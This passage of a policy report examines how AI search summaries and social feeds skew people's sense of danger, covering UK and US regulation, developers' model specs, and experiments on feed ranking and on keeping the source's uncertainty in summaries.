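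The CMA's January proposal would have required Google to ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers. Google objected that publishers couldn't act on such figures and that publishing them would help its rivals. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dropped the requirement for factuality metrics. The CMA reasoned that people would learn little from a score for Google alone, because they couldn't compare it with other services, and that it had no evidence that Google was less accurate than those services. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality. The CMA also rejected a special complaints process for wrongly attributed content, because Google indexes several billion websites and might face complaints from a significant share of them.

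The opt-out could change which dangers AI Overviews emphasise. Suppose an overview about the station draws on six crime reports and four pages of statistics. If publishers withdrew three of the crime reports and Google didn't replace them, crime reports would fall from 60% to 43% of the sources. But if one of those three was the only page to mention that this was the third attack in ten years, readers would lose the fact that best shows how rare such attacks are.

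The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) adds a duty to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features. Google has until 17 December to comply. The duty protects businesses from unfair treatment, but a formula that ranked stories by how many outlets covered them could be objective and still favour stories about murder over stories about heart disease.

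### Free speech and immunity in the United States

American law makes a duty of proportion much harder to impose. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. This protection fits a list of links well but fits generated text poorly, because the same law counts anyone who helps create or develop information as its provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds.

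Losing that immunity would not make a company liable for an alarming answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader, given the chatbot's warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. The Munich judges reached nearly the opposite conclusion about readers. Neither approach helps someone misled by true statements, since American defamation law also requires a falsehood.

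A law requiring balance would also have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform that compiles and orders posts by its own standards is engaged in expression, and that the government may not interfere just to produce what it considers a better mix of views. The majority left open whether this reasoning applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The Court does not seem to have decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

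From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In 1974, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Chatbots don't need a frequency, so the newspaper case is probably the better guide to whether the law could require balance from them.

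### Standards without legal force

The BBC and the EBU published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* alongside their 2025 audit. It describes what makes a good answer to a news question, using much the same criteria as the audit, and lists the ways answers fail.

Context is the criterion most relevant to danger, and Copilot's answer about the doubling of bird flu outbreaks would fail it. But evaluators apply these criteria to one answer at a time, so a chatbot could pass every evaluation while giving a hundred excellent answers about murder and none about heart disease.

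AI developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views fairly without giving undue weight to fringe ones, and to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. It prefers right answers to be confident and wrong answers to be hedged. It also forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including through "selective emphasis".

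Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even when the evidence conflicts with the positions of official bodies. Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic also wants it to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect society as a whole. Anthropic adds that this doesn't justify false balance.

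Both companies therefore recognise that true statements can mislead, which the AI Act and the Munich ruling largely don't address. But their rules are aimed at models that try to steer or deceive. A model whose search returns six reports of one attack can summarise them honestly and still leave a false impression. Users can't enforce either document. The companies use them to train and assess models, which don't always comply. Researchers could test compliance by giving a chatbot a mixture of crime reports and statistics and checking which it leaves out.

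### The argument for a duty of proportion

*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by Yale law professor Jack Balkin, provides the most developed legal basis for such a duty, though Balkin did not propose the duty himself. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of the people who depend on them. Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar position because they know a great deal about their users, who can't see how the service works and have to trust it. He reasoned that since the law can restrict what a doctor tells a patient without violating free speech, it could also stop these companies from using their position against their users.

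A doctor can mislead a patient without lying, for example by describing a rare complication at length and leaving out the common one. If chatbot owners owed users duties comparable to a doctor's, an answer that gave a danger too much or too little weight could breach them even if every sentence was true. The comparison suits chatbots better than feeds because people tell chatbots about their fears and ask for advice. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, reports a related argument by a speaker named Eckrodt that people's access to balanced news shouldn't depend on opaque systems that make plausible but false statements.

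Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to Jack Balkin's proposal that online companies owe their users a duty of loyalty, because company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If alarming posts keep people on a site that sells advertising, its directors cannot serve both users and shareholders. Balkin's supporters can answer that the law often limits what companies may do for their shareholders. But the objection still shows that a vague duty of loyalty would achieve little without specific rules.

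A specific rule might compare output with sources, and stop a feed from giving a danger more than, say, 1.25 times its share of the available articles. This would avoid the dispute about how to measure harm, but a rule that treated any large departure from the sources as a fault could penalise improvements. If crime took up 20% of the articles but only 10% of a chatbot's answers, and the lower figure was closer to crime's share of harm, such a rule would push the chatbot back towards the newspapers' distortion.

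Duties about individual answers would be easier to defend. One rule could require a summary to keep the absolute risk and the main expressions of doubt from the original article. Another could require an answer to "how dangerous is this?" to include a reliable figure for how often the harm occurs, if one exists. Both rules follow from the Munich court's point that a company can check a summary against its sources.

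### The case against

Any rule about overall proportion needs someone to choose the measure of harm, and that choice is partly political. Counting deaths can rank risks differently from counting lost years of life, and neither measure includes fear or injustice. A government that chose the measure would have a direct interest in the result. For example, a government facing an election after a rise in knife crime would benefit from a rule that made knife crime less prominent.

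Since 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to spread "positive energy" and to favour content that fits mainstream values on home pages and trending lists. Democracies can also put pressure on companies. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet government principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies only to government purchases, but it could also affect what private users see, because a company may not want to train a separate model for them.

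A duty of proportion could also suppress justified alarm, because people often need news about a danger before it has killed anyone. At the end of January 2020, the United States had recorded no deaths from Covid-19, while flu had killed an estimated 10,000 Americans that season. A feed that matched coverage to deaths would have shown plenty about flu and nothing about Covid, which killed more than 300,000 Americans by the end of the year.

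Warnings can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. If p is the probability of harm, L the loss a warning would prevent and C the cost of acting on it, a warning is worth giving when

p × L > C

Suppose that after a chemical spill, bottled water costs a family €5 and drinking contaminated tap water would do €2,000 of harm. The warning is worthwhile if the chance of contamination is above 0.25%, or 1 in 400. At that level, 399 of 400 warnings would turn out to be unnecessary. Someone looking back might accuse the company of exaggerating, although each warning was sensible at the time.

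Liability can make this worse by punishing only one kind of mistake. Under the Munich ruling, a fish smokehouse could sue if an AI Overview falsely linked its products to food poisoning. The smokehouse would have no reason to sue if the overview falsely called them safe, and a customer who became ill would have to prove that the answer led to the illness. Google's cheapest response might be to leave out warnings about named businesses, including true ones.

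These objections are much weaker against a law that makes companies measure how much attention a danger gets than against one that dictates the amount. The Commission could already ask Google and OpenAI, as part of their risk assessments, to report how prominent the main causes of death are in their answers and in the sources behind them, using several measures of harm. Companies and publishers would still choose the stories. But a company could start to treat a published figure as a target and improve it by saying less about crime.

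## Feed and summary designs tested as remedies

Researchers have tested several changes to feeds and summaries that companies could make without waiting for a law. Most of the feed experiments aimed to reduce political hostility, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people perceive risk. Research on how to explain a risk is more relevant, but much of it predates AI summaries.

### Two alternatives to ranking by engagement

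Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. X uses a similar principle for Community Notes, where the corrections users add to posts need support from people who usually disagree. Intelligence-based ranking promotes posts likely to make a group's overall judgement more accurate, even if its members still disagree.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared both with more familiar feeds. They presented the final version at a computing conference in April 2026. In the first stage, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

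In the second stage, about 1,000 other people rated their beliefs from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and rated their beliefs again. Each person saw one of five kinds of feed:

- **Random:** any three posts
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, whether up or down
- **Personalised engagement:** the posts that the reader's own political side upvoted most
- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes
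- **Intelligence:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to skip

The idea behind the last rule is that your own side may be neglecting useful facts that the other side has noticed.

The researchers measured error as the squared distance between a belief and the outcome, which was 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For any group,

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of beliefs

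Suppose two people rate an event's chances at 20 and 80 out of 100, and it doesn't happen. Their average is 50, so the group's squared error is 2,500. The variance of their ratings is 900, which makes the average individual squared error 3,400. If both people moved to 50, the average individual error would fall to 2,500 and they could appear to have learned something, even though the group's average would be just as wrong as before.

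The table shows how often a group that saw an alternative feed did better than a group that saw the feed in the first column. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence: accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
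| The other alternative | 33% | 57% | 59% |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement ranking, but less than random selection. Intelligence-based ranking appeared to inform readers better than every other design except plain engagement ranking, whose posts readers considered the least civil and most emotional.

Personalised engagement, the closest match to most real feeds, got the most upvotes, and readers rated its posts the most insightful. It also led to the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs.

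The percentages make the differences look more reliable than they are. About 200 people saw each feed, and the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 from them, so any two groups from the same feed shared about half their members. A chance difference between the people who saw one feed and those who saw another would therefore show up in many of the draws. The accuracy results also depend on only three forecasts, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* describes the effects as highly topic-specific.

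Neither alternative would necessarily correct a salience distortion. Liberals and conservatives might both upvote a frightening post about the station stabbing. Intelligence-based ranking has a more suitable goal, but this version searches political disagreements for neglected facts, and neither party has much reason to promote facts about heart disease.

ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes another proposal, mixing some random posts into a personalised feed. Adding random news articles could reduce a feed's amplification, but the articles would still reflect the imbalance in newspapers' coverage.

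### Six months on three platforms

The largest field test is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- moving compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up
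- doing the same while moving insults and moral outrage down
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties
- adding news from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political views, up to 15% of the feed

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is tiny, and with ten main outcomes, one could easily reach significance by chance. But the effect was in the same direction for all five alternatives, and its size is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

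The outcomes closest to a sense of danger didn't change. People became no better at telling real recent headlines from altered ones, even when their feeds contained extra news. Their views on how far the other party's supporters would justify political violence didn't change either. Answers to short surveys inside the feed about how likely those supporters were to turn violent after a contested election also showed no effect.

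These null results don't rule out small effects. The knowledge test had only five headlines at a time, so someone could have learned a lot that it didn't cover. Few people answered the surveys inside the feed, and only 3,739 completed the final questionnaire. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

One smaller result is more encouraging. People with altered feeds became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100. This question covers something close to the mistrust Gerbner associated with heavy television viewing. But trust was a secondary outcome, so another study would need to confirm the result.

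A feed can also affect how accurately people judge each other. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky. Their "diversified extremity" feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. Compared with an engagement-based feed, it showed people less toxic content and gave them a more accurate idea of how unacceptable others found it. People using the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more after the 2024 election.

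The same design might help in a town where one account posts about every break-in. But a flood agency that issues hourly warnings also posts constantly, so a company would need an exception for emergencies.

### How to state a risk

A feed can only rearrange or add posts, whereas a summary can explain how large a danger is. Experiments support several ways of explaining this.

Absolute risk is how many people in a group something happens to, while relative risk compares two groups, as in "18% higher". In studies of medical treatments, people generally thought the same benefit was larger when they saw only the relative figure. To interpret an absolute risk such as "seven in 100", readers also need to know whether it covers a year or a lifetime and how many people would have become ill anyway.

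**Natural frequencies** are counts from a single group of people. Suppose 1,000 people take a cancer test. Ten have cancer, and the test finds eight of them, but it also comes back positive for 50 of the 990 people without cancer. So eight of the 58 people who test positive, or 14%, have cancer. A report that the test "detects 80% of cancers" would be correct, but someone who tested positive might think they had an 80% chance of cancer. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved problems like this 16% of the time when the numbers were given as probabilities and 46% of the time when they were given as natural frequencies.

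**Uncertainty** is clearer in numbers than in words alone. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of UN climate reports took "very likely", which the reports used for a probability above 90%, to mean considerably less. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared next to the phrase. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. They ran one of their experiments on the BBC News website.

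### From headline to summary

A headline could read "Daily bacon raises bowel cancer risk by 18%". The International Agency for Research on Cancer cited that figure in its 2015 announcement about processed meat as the increase in risk for every 50 grams eaten per day, with plausible values from 10% to 28%.

About 6 in 100 people in the UK get bowel cancer at some point in their lives. An 18% increase gives

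6 × 1.18 = 7.1 in 100

or about one extra case per 100 people. The plausible range runs from 6.6 to 7.7 cases. The starting figure already includes people who eat bacon, so the risk for someone who eats none is slightly lower.

How large this increase sounds depends heavily on the time period. About 66 in 100,000 people in the UK get bowel cancer each year, and an 18% increase would make that 78. Those 12 extra cases per 100,000 people in a year describe roughly the same danger as one extra case per 100 people over a lifetime.

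A summary that used these formats might read:

> People who eat an extra 50 grams of processed meat every day, about two rashers of bacon, have an 18% higher risk of bowel cancer. About 6 in 100 people in the UK get the disease during their lives. If all 100 ate the extra meat, about 7 would get it. The increase could plausibly be from 10% to 28%, and other differences between heavy and light meat eaters may explain part of it.

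### Instructions that keep the doubts

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the source's level of certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as if for the New York Times. With a plain instruction, 64.3% of the rewrites sounded either more or less certain than the original. Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced the figure to 41.9%.

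The instructions mainly reduced the bias toward overstatement. Overstatements had been 1.6 times as common as understatements and became about equally common, but two in five sentences still had the wrong level of certainty. By the same measure, 23.9% of human-written news sentences about scientific findings differed in certainty from the original, although their writers had more context and a different task.

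Larger models didn't solve the problem. Given the plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences and GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%. Making the models' word choices less random increased the errors, although it had reduced other kinds of distortion in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains. A language model judged all the sentences, and the people who checked its judgements often disagreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

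Instructions to preserve uncertainty also helped only partly in summaries of hospital notes. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, told three models to use only the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain. When a model mentioned a diagnosis, the instruction made it 7 to 19 percentage points more likely to keep the original level of doubt. Even in the best results, models kept it for only 63% of the diagnoses they mentioned in summaries for doctors, and 48% in plain-language versions for patients, who are less able to spot a missing "possible".

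One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly identified the level of doubt in 78% of short excerpts when asked. It could often recognise doubt that it failed to keep when rewriting, so a second step that compares each draft with the article might work better than longer instructions. Belem and colleagues suggest rejecting drafts that change the level of certainty, but they didn't test this. Extra training is another option. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a method that made models' hedges better match their own uncertainty, though a model's uncertainty isn't the same as the uncertainty expressed in an article.

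### Counting, combining and showing the whole article

Natural frequencies may help models as well as people. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, asked models to count how many reviews or political posts in a set expressed each view before summarising the set. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on one measure of unfairness from 30.8 to 27.3 but raised a small Llama model's score from 28.0 to 33.9. The method generally worked better in larger models and when combined with step-by-step reasoning.

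A chatbot could use the same idea to count separate attacks instead of articles, so that six reports of one stabbing don't seem like six stabbings. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, built a similar system that maps the events in articles with opposing political views, identifies which articles describe the same event, and uses the map to guide a neutral summary. Human judges found its summaries less biased in wording and choice of information. However, the system was built to address political slant, and combining articles won't supply the crime rate if none of them mentions it.

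Other fixes address framing. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries changed the tone of the original in 21.9% of cases. Two changes to how the models produced summaries showed promise, mainly in small and mid-sized models, but no method worked best for every model. Zhou and Zhang recommend that services rating stories by their headlines give the model the full article, which reduced the bias in their tests, and disclose whether the model saw it.

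There seems to be no published test of news summaries that add a base rate missing from the article. Such summaries would also score worse on some accuracy tests. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, for example, a correct crime rate from another source would have counted as a sentence that couldn't be verified from the article. Training a summariser to score well on that measure would make it less likely to add base rates, which are one of the most useful things it could add.

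### What the remedies cost

The bacon headline has 8 words, and the fuller summary has 73. Xu and colleagues' mock search summaries covered a whole topic in about 100 words, so explaining one risk well would leave little room for anything else. A phone notification has room for perhaps one comparison, and "from 6 to 7 in 100 over a lifetime" is more useful there than "18%".

Better feeds may also reduce the time people spend on some platforms. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly those who saw extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, told the Max Planck Institute that a better algorithm has little value if people leave the platform. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative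 SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the researchers think regulation may be necessary, because platforms might not adopt designs that threaten their business.

A calmer format can make a serious danger seem trivial. About one extra case of bowel cancer per 100 people may not worry someone choosing breakfast, but if 10 million people ate the extra meat, there would be about 108,000 more cases over their lifetimes. A health minister needs to know both the individual risk and the total number of extra cases.

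Filters can also keep out warnings that people need. The feed that challenged stereotypes did not add strongly pessimistic posts, which might include a scientist's justified warning about a new virus. The feed of posts that both parties would value excluded local politics from its later additions, so those would probably not have included a post about a town council's response to a chemical spill.

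Base rates are most misleading when a danger is new or growing. Suppose a contaminated food makes 1 person ill in the first week, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the following weeks. Averaged over a year, those 31 cases come to about 0.6 a week. If the doubling continues, there will be 32 cases next week, more than 50 times that average. A summary of an outbreak should therefore give the latest count and the trend as well as the yearly rate.

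The station has the same problem on a smaller scale. Three attacks in ten years is a good guide to the risk on an ordinary evening, but not on Friday night before the police have caught the attacker. A chatbot that gave only the ten-year figure would be accurate, but it would reassure people when they had good reason to stay away.
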